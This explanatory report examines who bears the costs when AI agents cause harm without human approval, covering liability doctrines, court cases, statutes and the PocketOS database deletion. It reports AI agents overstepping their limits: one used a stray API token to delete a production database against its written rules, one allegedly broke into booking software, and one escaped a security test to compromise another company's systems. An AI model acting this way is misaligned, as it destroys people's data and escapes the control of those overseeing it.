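# Who bears the costs when AI agents fail without supervision

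## The parties, the kinds of cost, and the legal routes to recovery

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running commands or making purchases, toward a goal a person has given it. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for someone to read, an agent can search files, log in to accounts and send instructions to other companies' computers, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. In 2026, a coding agent called Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* (2026).

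Many agent products have approval gates, where the agent must stop until a person allows the next action. Gates slow the work down, and users can often switch them off. An unsupervised failure is a harmful agent action that no person approved or reviewed before it took effect. The party that bears the cost of such a failure is often not the one whose choices did most to cause it.

### The parties

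An agent is rarely the work of one company. A model developer trains the AI model, and a product maker builds the software that gives the model its tools and standing instructions. This report calls both developers, and sometimes they are the same firm. A cloud host runs the servers and databases on which the agent acts. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work in its own operations or offers it to customers, and the user is the person who gives it a task. In a small firm, the user and the deployer may be the same person.

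A third party is anyone who suffers harm from an agent without having a contract with its developer or deployer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a small example from Australia. A man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer, who had not agreed to any of this. Responsibility is harder to trace when a business builds its agent on an open model, which anyone may download, because the model's developer may not know that the business exists.

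### The kinds of cost

The direct loss is the value of whatever the agent destroyed, spent or gave away. Repair includes restoring data, reversing payments and finding out what happened. Lost business covers the sales a firm misses while its systems are down and the customers who leave afterwards. Harm to others covers both the deployer's customers and third parties.

Prevention and supervision cost money whether or not anything goes wrong. A deployer pays people to review an agent's actions, waits while they do it, and pays for backups and monitoring. These costs can be large. In 2026, Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that roughly 86 per cent of them said agents required more work in manual oversight than they saved through efficiency. Rubrik sells security products, so the figure deserves some caution, but it explains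 why deployers want to remove approval gates. Removing a gate cuts a cost the deployer pays every day and raises the chance of a loss that may fall on someone else.

### How a loss moves from one party to another

A loss stays with whoever suffers it unless a law or a contract shifts it to someone else, so the party that first bears a cost may not be the one that finally bears it. If an agent wipes a shop's order records, the shop bears the loss first. Its insurer may reimburse it and then recover the money from the company that made the agent, and that company may pass the cost to its customers by raising prices. Recovering money takes time and usually lawyers, so small losses tend to stay with whoever first suffered them. Four legal routes to recovery matter most.

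**Contract.** The parties to a deal can agree in advance who will bear which loss. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, says that contract law gives people a power to create duties to one another, whereas tort law, the law of civil wrongs, imposes duties on them. Software companies mostly use this power to leave losses with their customers. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for the coding agent Cursor, as of September 2026, a customer who turns on automatic code execution accepts all the risks, including outages and data loss. Another clause caps what the customer can recover. These terms cannot remove a third party's claim, because a contract binds only its parties. But they can pass some of the cost of that claim back to the customer, who promises to cover Anysphere's losses from misuse of the product.

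**Negligence.** A victim can claim that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. This is difficult to apply to AI because norms of reasonable practice are still emerging. The opacity of AI models is perhaps a smaller obstacle. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability, contrary to much of the earlier scholarship. He argues that it is flexible enough for general-purpose models and takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. Claims over agents' failures face a further obstacle because many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a lost booking.

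**Vicarious liability.** An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applied to AI agents, the rule would make a deployer liable for its agent's acts much as it is for a clerk's. But the doctrine requires a wrong by a person, and the law does not currently treat software as a person. To extend the rule, a court would need a substitute for that requirement, such as asking whether the same act by a human employee would have been careless.

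Under **strict product liability**, the victim must show that a product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that the maker was careless. The Cato Institute's 1977 article *Products Liability* gives the classic example of a Coke bottle that explodes in the buyer's hand. Under the traditional rules, the claim failed if someone had mishandled the bottle or the buyer had misused it. A company that makes agents could similarly argue that its customer gave the agent too much access. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he doubts American courts would hold AI makers strictly liable under existing law, at least where judges regard the technology as useful to society. In the European Union, by contrast, a product liability directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm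 from defective commercial AI software.

### The cheapest cost avoider

These routes can place the loss from the same accident on different parties, so a legislator or judge needs a way to choose among them. The most influential one comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. According to Coleman, Calabresi shifted the question from whether one person should compensate another to what society should do about accidents in general. He divided the costs into three kinds. Primary costs are those of accidents and of preventing them. Secondary costs come from how a loss is borne, since a loss that ruins one person may be bearable when many share it. Tertiary costs are those of running the legal system.

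The main goal is to minimise the sum of accident costs and prevention costs. It follows that some accidents are not worth preventing. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a precaution that rules it out is worth taking only if its cost *C* satisfies

*C* < *p* × *L*.

Often more than one party could take a suitable precaution, and it would be wasteful for all of them to do so. The cheapest cost avoider is the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi proposed replacing the inquiry into fault with simpler strict liability rules that place the loss on that party.

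Suppose that each year an agent has a 1 in 500 chance of deleting a customer's database, and that the deletion would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $200 a year. Suppose also that the cloud host could prevent the deletion with an undo period costing $5 per customer, the deployer with $150 of staff time, and the model developer with extra training costing $400 per customer. The host is then the cheapest cost avoider. The deployer's precaution would be worth taking if it were the only one available, but the developer's would not be worth taking at all. If the law placed the loss on the deployer, the deployer might spend the $150 or pay the host to add the undo period. Where such bargains are easy to make, it matters less who initially bears the loss under the law.

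Nobody has numbers like these for agents, and much of the disagreement about who should pay is about what those numbers would be. Coleman raises a separate objection of principle, that accidents have other features that might matter morally, such as whether someone did wrong or infringed a right. He came to think that Calabresi's change of question had done more harm than good. A person whose data an agent destroys may feel that the careless party owes them something, even if a different party could have prevented the loss for less.

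### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software meant to be separate from the live, or "production", system. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud host Railway held PocketOS's database on its servers.

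The fullest account is a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent found that a login did not work and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent Railway one command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The most recent backup that PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

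Railway confirmed the central facts. The company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The nine seconds, the token's original purpose and the safety rules in the agent's instructions rest on Crane's word. Crane relied partly on a text that the agent produced when he asked it to explain itself. In that text, which the press called a confession, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The text is weak evidence because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes, AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and agents can be sycophantic.

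PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Critics said that the company had allowed the agent too much access. Crane replied, in a post that Information Age quotes, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* guesses that PocketOS had also turned off Cursor's approval gate. Crane's post does not give the approval settings, and the guess concerns Cursor's connections to outside tools, whereas the agent sent its command directly to Railway. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* says that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could not stop it, but his own post does not mention this.

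According to Crane, Anysphere had advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying a production environment. Anthropic supplied the model. A few days after the deletion, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company.

Railway's part is the best documented, because the company described it. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the same request sent through the API had no such window. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that the token in this case had the widest access available, but conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis written for insurers, describes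 the problem as a gap between what the agent was apparently permitted to do, which excluded touching production, and what its access made possible. According to the analysis, written rules would not have closed the gap, and production credentials, deletion commands and backups had to be technically out of the agent's reach or require independent approval.

PocketOS first restored its three-month-old backup. Press reports such as *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describe an outage of more than 30 hours. But Crane wrote in his post that after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and that by then his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Railway then restored the missing data, apparently in full, from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. Crane announced the recovery by Monday 27 April.

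Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane had written earlier that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but on either one, most of the disruption came from waiting for the repair, which itself added very little.

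| Cost | First bearer | What happened next | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of booking and customer records | PocketOS and the rental firms | Railway restored the data within about three days | Crane and Railway |
| Recovery work and changes to the API | Railway | Railway absorbed the cost, at least at first | Railway |
| Rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails | PocketOS and the rental firms | No reported compensation | Crane only |
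| Mismatch between billing records and the old backup | PocketOS | Crane expected weeks of work; the later recovery may have reduced it | Crane only |
| Saturday pick-ups without records | Rental firms and their customers | No reported compensation | Crane only |

The rental firms were PocketOS's customers, so they could seek compensation under their contracts with PocketOS. The drivers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars were third parties. Crane wrote that the firms had no record of who they were, but did not say whether anyone went without a car. A driver who lost an hour at the counter would be very unlikely to sue, and so probably bore that loss.

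PocketOS contacted lawyers. It would have had difficulty recovering its losses from Anysphere if Anysphere's standard terms applied, although larger customers can negotiate separate agreements and the wording in April may have differed from the September version. PocketOS could have sued Railway for negligence over the missing undo period, or Anysphere over the guardrails that failed, but either company could have answered that PocketOS was careless with its token. Press reports from the following week include no mention of a payment between any of the companies.

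Railway was probably the cheapest cost avoider. It already had a 48-hour delay on its website and extended it to the API within days, which suggests the precaution cost little. This is not certain, because PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy of its data with another provider, perhaps for little money. If it was Railway, that is awkward for the wider debate, which focuses much more on developers, deployers and users than on hosts.

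### Three positions on who should pay

One position is that the deployer should pay, because it chooses the task, decides what the agent can access and whether a person must approve its actions, and profits from the work. Many of PocketOS's critics in effect made this argument.

Others would place the loss on the developer, who designs the agent and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Lior takes roughly this view in her comments to Axios, saying that frontier AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though firms that host and deploy models may bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

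A third view is that the law should mostly leave losses where contracts put them, which is now usually on the user or the business that bought the agent. Customers who want more protection can pay for it or buy insurance. This approach does the least for third parties, who had no chance to bargain.

The dispute is partly about money and fault: how to divide the loss when several parties contributed to it, whether a victim may collect all of it from one of them, and what happens if the party that owes the money cannot pay. It is also about time, since a loss can grow for as long as nobody notices it, and the party best placed to notice may not be the one that caused it. The rest is about supervision. A deployer that removes human approval takes a serious risk with other people's property if that approval reliably stops harmful actions, but it gives up much less, and is harder to blame, if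 reviewers approve most actions with little scrutiny. Either way, somebody has to decide how much evidence of safe behaviour an agent needs before it may act without approval, and whether a company that had such evidence should still pay when the agent fails.

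## The case that the business deploying the agent should pay

People who think the deployer should pay argue that it controls how the agent is used. The deployer decides which tasks the agent gets, which systems and credentials it can reach, and whether anyone watches it work. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, points out that none of these choices is in the developer's code. In his example, a sales team gives an agent write access to its customer records and asks it to merge duplicates. The agent merges two records that were not duplicates, and one customer's history disappears. Hennis holds the developer responsible for the merging logic if it was faulty, and the sales team responsible for giving an untested instruction and granting write access without a review step.

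The deployer also gains from the automation, and it is usually the only company the victim has dealt with. A customer whose order vanishes knows the shop, but probably doesn't know which model the shop's agent runs on or who built the software around it. If the shop must pay, the customer has one obvious party to claim from. The shop can then pursue its suppliers more easily than the customer could, because it has contracts with them and the agent's activity logs. This lowers what Calabresi calls tertiary costs, the costs of running the legal system.

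If a clerk sends a customer's refund to the wrong account, the clerk's employer is liable. If the firm escaped liability whenever software did the same job, it would have an incentive to replace its staff, even where the software did more damage. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year and causes $2,000 of expected harm to outsiders, while an agent would cost $45,000 and cause $10,000 of harm. The clerk is cheaper once the harm is included, at $52,000 against $55,000. But a firm that pays for its clerk's mistakes and not for its agent's will compare $52,000 with $45,000 and switch to the agent.

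This example shows only that someone in the supply chain should pay. If the developer owed the $10,000 and raised its price to match, the firm would face the same $55,000. But if the developer charges all its customers the same price, careful deployers share the losses caused by careless ones. A firm would then save nothing by keeping its agent away from the payments system, which is a reason to leave at least part of the loss with the deployer.

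### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The nearest thing to a precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. According to the chatbot's answer, a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

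Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

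Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence, so the decision does not make deployers strictly liable. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on that information led to a loss. But Rivers required very little proof of carelessness. Air Canada told him nothing about how it had chosen or tested the chatbot, and he did not look into it. It was enough that the answer was wrong and that Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. A deployer facing that standard would have to present evidence of the care it took.

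The decision carries limited authority. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*, and its rulings do not bind the courts. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to file them, so Rivers never had to decide whether suitable wording would have protected the airline. Nobody had brought the chatbot's supplier into the case, so he did not have to divide the loss between the supplier and the airline. Barry Sookman, in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees the case as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Extending it to agents would take a larger step, because Moffatt relied on a statement that the airline had published to its customers, and an agent can harm people who have not relied on any statement, such as a stranger whose data it deletes.

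### California's AB 316

California barred the same excuse by statute in Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI, given in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, plainly includes agents, because it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

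The ban applies to developers, deployers and users, without ranking them. Defendants keep every other affirmative defence, can present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may still show that another person or entity was at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

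Suppose a delivery company's agent cancels a stranger's order and the stranger sues. The company can no longer argue that the agent acted alone. It can still offer evidence that the developer sold a defective product, and the developer, if sued, can reply that the company gave the agent too much access. The stranger must still establish a ground for liability, such as a lack of ordinary care. The section doesn't fix anyone's share of the loss, but it probably stops a defendant from assigning a share to the agent, which is neither a person nor an entity. The loss should therefore stay among people and companies that can pay.

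Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It may turn out narrower than its supporters hope, because a company that cannot argue that its agent acted autonomously can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. With an unpredictable system, the two arguments are similar. A judge will have to decide how specific the foresight must be, since many deployers could have predicted that an agent with power to delete data might delete the wrong data, but few could have predicted the exact command that destroys a database.

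### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

English law has no equivalent statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, set out how it thinks existing law applies. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind the courts, but they are likely to consult it. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and courts to turn to negligence where there is no relevant contract.

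Much of the analysis of negligence supports the view that the deployer should pay. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable than developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. This is because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its developer to foresee them all. The taskforce also thinks that professionals who use AI will probably be negligent if they fail to check that a system suits the task or to oversee its outputs, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. If a business presents a chatbot as communicating with its authority, a court is likely to treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own, much as Rivers did.

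Liability is less clear when an AI system acts autonomously. The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for the resulting harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy, and how much supervision someone exercised or should have exercised. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* presents this as a warning to developers that their exposure to liability grows with their system's autonomy. But the phrase "and/or" applies equally to deployers. If anything, the mention of supervision suggests that deployers are more exposed, because they usually decide whether a person reviews the agent's actions.

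The EU's AI Act also assigns duties by role. Once the relevant provisions apply, deployers of AI systems classed as high-risk must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Hennis adds that a deployer that substantially modifies such a system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the provider's duties as well. These regulatory duties do not by themselves entitle a victim to compensation, but a court could well consider them when deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care.

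### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a blunter version of the argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes the remark and reports that, in Ferguson's view, talking about agents as if they were people is an attempt to avoid liability. Ferguson also said that when AI companies had described systems escaping human control, the audit trails later showed that the systems had done what they were told. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, cautions that no rule, statute or court ruling backs these remarks. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and does not decide private claims for damages.

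Commentators disagree about whom Ferguson had in mind. According to Hennis, Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. Ferguson did suggest that the FTC might use its existing authority over undisclosed data breaches against AI developers, and within days there were reports that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Hennis argues that Ferguson's reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, which is often the deployer's own staff. Zweifel-Keegan thinks businesses will need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits were enforced.

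Ferguson's earlier record supports the deployer view better than the Austin remarks do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson argued that a supplier is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to ensure that earlier investigations did not advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). Under Ferguson's approach, the maker of a general-purpose agent would often escape liability, leaving the business that used it responsible.

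One weakness of the comparison with a tool is that, by Crane's account, the PocketOS agent broke its written safety rules and so did more than carry out an instruction. Brinsa responds by also considering access, since people had supplied the token that made the deletion possible. This is sensible, but it makes the argument harder to apply, because a deployer may not know everything the agent can do, even though it knows what it told the agent to do.

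### How far an agent resembles an employee

The UKJT refused to apply the employment rule directly, because an AI system is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a firm could still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, and that some duties are "non-delegable", so handing the work to someone else does not discharge them. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. A&O Shearman describe the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic software. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the software even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Non-delegable duties come close to what advocates of deployer liability want, but they cover only a few special relationships, which do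 not include a shop's relationship with a passer-by.

A legislature could go further and create a new rule for agents, so it matters whether the reasons for employer liability also apply to agents. Two of those reasons are that the employer profits from the work and that employees can rarely afford to pay for the harm they do. Both apply at least as strongly to agents, since the business profits from an agent's work and the agent has no wages or savings.

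The third common reason is that the employer can prevent harm by selecting, training and disciplining its staff. The analogy is weaker here because a deployer has less control over an agent. It can choose between products, restrict what the agent can reach, and switch it off, but it usually can't inspect the model's inner workings or retrain it, and the developer may replace the model with a new version that behaves differently. An employee also has personal reasons to be careful, such as keeping a job or professional licence or avoiding a lawsuit. Liability cannot deter an agent, so it has to work by deterring the people around it. That strengthens the case for making somebody pay, but it also favours placing liability on whoever can change how the agent behaves.

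These limits matter less when a developer runs its own agent. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI agent undergoing a security test escaped its controlled environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so a rule that made deployers pay would have applied to the company that could retrain the model.

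Under employment law, an employer can be liable even for an act it had forbidden, provided the employee did it as a way of doing the job. The employer is generally not liable when the employee was acting for private purposes. By that test, an agent that deletes a storage volume to fix a login is still doing its job, so its deployer could not escape liability by showing that its written rules forbade the deletion.

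Rules that depend on intent are harder to apply to agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that American hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents. Zweifel-Keegan cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent breaks into a booking system that nobody told it to enter, its deployer may have lacked that intent, and the law does not recognise intent in software. The victim might then have no claim under the Act, even though a human intruder would have been liable. A rule modelled on employment would need a substitute for the agent's missing intent.

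An AI agent may be more like a worker on loan from a staffing agency than an ordinary employee. The agency selects the worker and perhaps trains them, while the client directs their daily work. When such a worker makes a mistake, American courts generally decide which business is liable by asking which one had the right to control the act in question. For an AI agent, the answer is often both, because the deployer controls the agent's task and access while the developer controls its general tendencies.

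### Whether small deployers can protect themselves

Many deployers are small firms that cannot judge how reliable a model is. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 10,000 tasks, and a firm gives it 20 tasks a day for 250 days a year. The firm has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such failure in its first year, and might reasonably conclude that the agent is safe. The developer, which may receive reports from thousands of customers, is much more likely to notice the pattern. Making the small firm pay would punish it for not knowing about a risk it had no practical way to discover.

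The deploying business may also be unable to pass the loss on. A&O Shearman describes deployers and application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they are exposed to customers' claims but can't always get matching protection from their suppliers. Standard vendor terms often make this worse.

The reply is that a deployer can reduce the damage without knowing how likely it is. The firm may have no idea of the probability *p* of a failure, but it can lower the loss *L* by keeping backups and limiting the agent's permissions. Suppose a separate backup costs $100 a year and would cut the loss from a deleted database from $100,000 to $2,000. The backup is worth buying if

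*p* > 100 / 98,000,

or roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. The firm doesn't need an accurate estimate of the risk, only a view on whether it exceeds that figure. Since a backup also protects against careless staff and broken disks, the answer will usually be yes. Limiting the agent's credentials may cost even less.

This reply works better for lost data than for other kinds of harm. Brinsa describes an agent that handles customer complaints. An employee asks it to draft a response, but the deployer has connected it to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends out private information, a backup can't undo the disclosure. The deployer could have withheld access to email, but a business that buys an agent to answer complaints presumably wants the answers sent. Expecting deployers to limit permissions therefore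 means expecting them to give up some of what they paid for. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much it would have cost the developer to add a confirmation step.

PocketOS had little way to estimate how often its agent would search for a stray token, but a recent copy of its database with another provider would have shortened the disruption whatever the agent did. On the deployer view, that is enough reason for PocketOS to compensate the rental firms, even if Railway could have prevented the deletion more cheaply.

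## The case that the developer should pay

A deployer can lower the loss *L* from an agent's failure by keeping backups and restricting access, but it can do little about the probability *p* that the agent misbehaves. That probability depends mostly on how the developer trained the model and built the product around it, which is the first reason to make developers pay. Only the developer can run the model through thousands of simulated jobs before release, retrain it when it does badly, and send the corrected version to every customer at once.

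The developer also has far more evidence of failures than any one customer. If, as supposed earlier, agents commit one destructive act in every 10,000 tasks, a developer with 2,000 customers who each assign 20 tasks a day should expect four failures a day. A single customer may well go a year without seeing one.

Suppose each failure costs $1,000 on average. Over 250 working days, the 2,000 customers together lose about $1 million. A change in training that halved the failure rate would save them $500,000 a year, but only $250 each, so no single customer would fund it. A developer that owed the whole $1 million would spend up to $500,000 on the change. It could also cover the full loss by adding $500 to each customer's annual price, which is easier to bear than a loss that ruins one unlucky firm.

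Customers who haven't yet seen a failure can't tell which agent is safer. If they could, they would in theory pay up to $250 a year more for the safer one, and the developer would make the same improvement without being liable.

Developers also set the default level of supervision. They choose whether an approval gate is on when the product arrives, which actions trigger it and how easily a user can switch it off. A small business that accepts the default settings has hardly made a decision about supervision.

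The argument is harder to apply when two companies count as the developer. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic could retrain the model, while Anysphere built the agent and its safeguards. Neither had any obvious way of knowing about the stray token on PocketOS's machine.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Two British Acts already move responsibility away from the person in the car as the car takes over the driving. A person who isn't steering or braking has little chance to prevent a collision. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whichever company was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge" from criminal liability for the way the car drives itself. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which the European think tank Interface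 produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes to treat AI agents in a similar way.

Interface sorts agents into five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks the agent handles, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user remains largely liable. At level 5, it chooses and carries out tasks with very little human involvement, and more of the liability moves to the developer. In its summary, Interface says responsibility starts to move at level 3, but in its fuller discussion it leaves the user in charge until level 4. It would consider strict liability for level 5 agents, and for level 4 agents only if checks such as sign-off for transactions did too little to reduce the risk.

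Interface uses "developer" to mean both the company that trained the model and the one that built the software around it. It would often hold them jointly responsible, because a victim can't easily find out which of them had control. It also expects the grades to influence design. If developers faced a higher standard of care for level 5 agents, they might prefer to sell agents with fixed approval points.

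Interface acknowledges several limits to the comparison. Cars do a narrower job than agents, and nobody has a reliable way to measure an agent's level. In April 2025 no self-driving cars were in use on British roads under the 2024 Act, so there was little evidence that the scheme worked. The Act also requires official authorisation before a car may drive itself, and agents have no equivalent.

The missing authorisation seems the most serious of these. A person who lets an authorised car drive relies on a regulator's judgement that this is safe, whereas a firm that switches off its coding agent's approval gate relies on its own. Switching off the gate may also move the same product from level 3 to level 4 or 5. If liability depended only on the level, the firm could pass its risk to the developer by changing a setting. Interface acknowledges this risk and would keep some liability on users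 for careless choices. Alternatively, liability could shift to the developer only for modes it had advertised as safe to leave unattended.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) is probably the fullest version of developer liability in current legislation. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

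Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon pays for an agent to tidy her computer, and the agent deletes twenty years of family photographs. Her claim would go through these steps.

An AI agent counts as a product under the European Union's product liability directive, which includes software in its definition. The directive's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, extend this to software that customers use over the internet and class AI providers as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

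The new directive applies only to agents that reached the market or entered service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. But under the recitals, an older agent counts as a new product from the date of any update that substantially modifies it. Replacing the underlying model might count as a substantial modification.

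She can claim from the company that made the agent, and from the model's developer if the model was a defective component. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the agent maker's instructions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this rule with JPMorgan's practice of leaving losses from its agent with the client, but adds that the directive covers harm to people, not lost money.

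A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so an agent that merely tidies badly isn't defective. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the effects of other products connected to it, and any ability it has to learn after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and a warning can't make an unsafe product safe. This leaves a developer little room to argue that nobody expected its agent's behaviour.

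She must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. For an agent, this would presumably include activity logs and test results.

The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely. Under the recitals, a claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain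 the system's inner workings. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The company can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be difficult for a kind of failure that newspapers have already reported, and member states may remove this defence for some products. A manufacturer can also normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software still under its control, including an update. The company can't use its contract terms to exclude its liability to the teacher. A court may reduce the award if she was partly at fault.

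A deployer can also take on a manufacturer's liability by modifying the agent. Suppose a travel company buys a general-purpose agent, gives it the power to make payments and offers it to customers. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, the change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. If the travel company made a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control, it becomes liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts it didn't change.

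A manufacturer keeps control, and so remains responsible for such additions, if it authorises or consents to them. According to the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. Most agents can connect to outside tools, so courts may have to decide whether a developer approved a particular connection or only made it possible.

### Whether PocketOS could claim

The teacher's photographs qualify because they are private data. If she could restore them from a backup at no cost, she would have no material loss to claim. The directive also covers death, personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property other than the defective product. Only people, not companies, have a right to compensation, but an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim.

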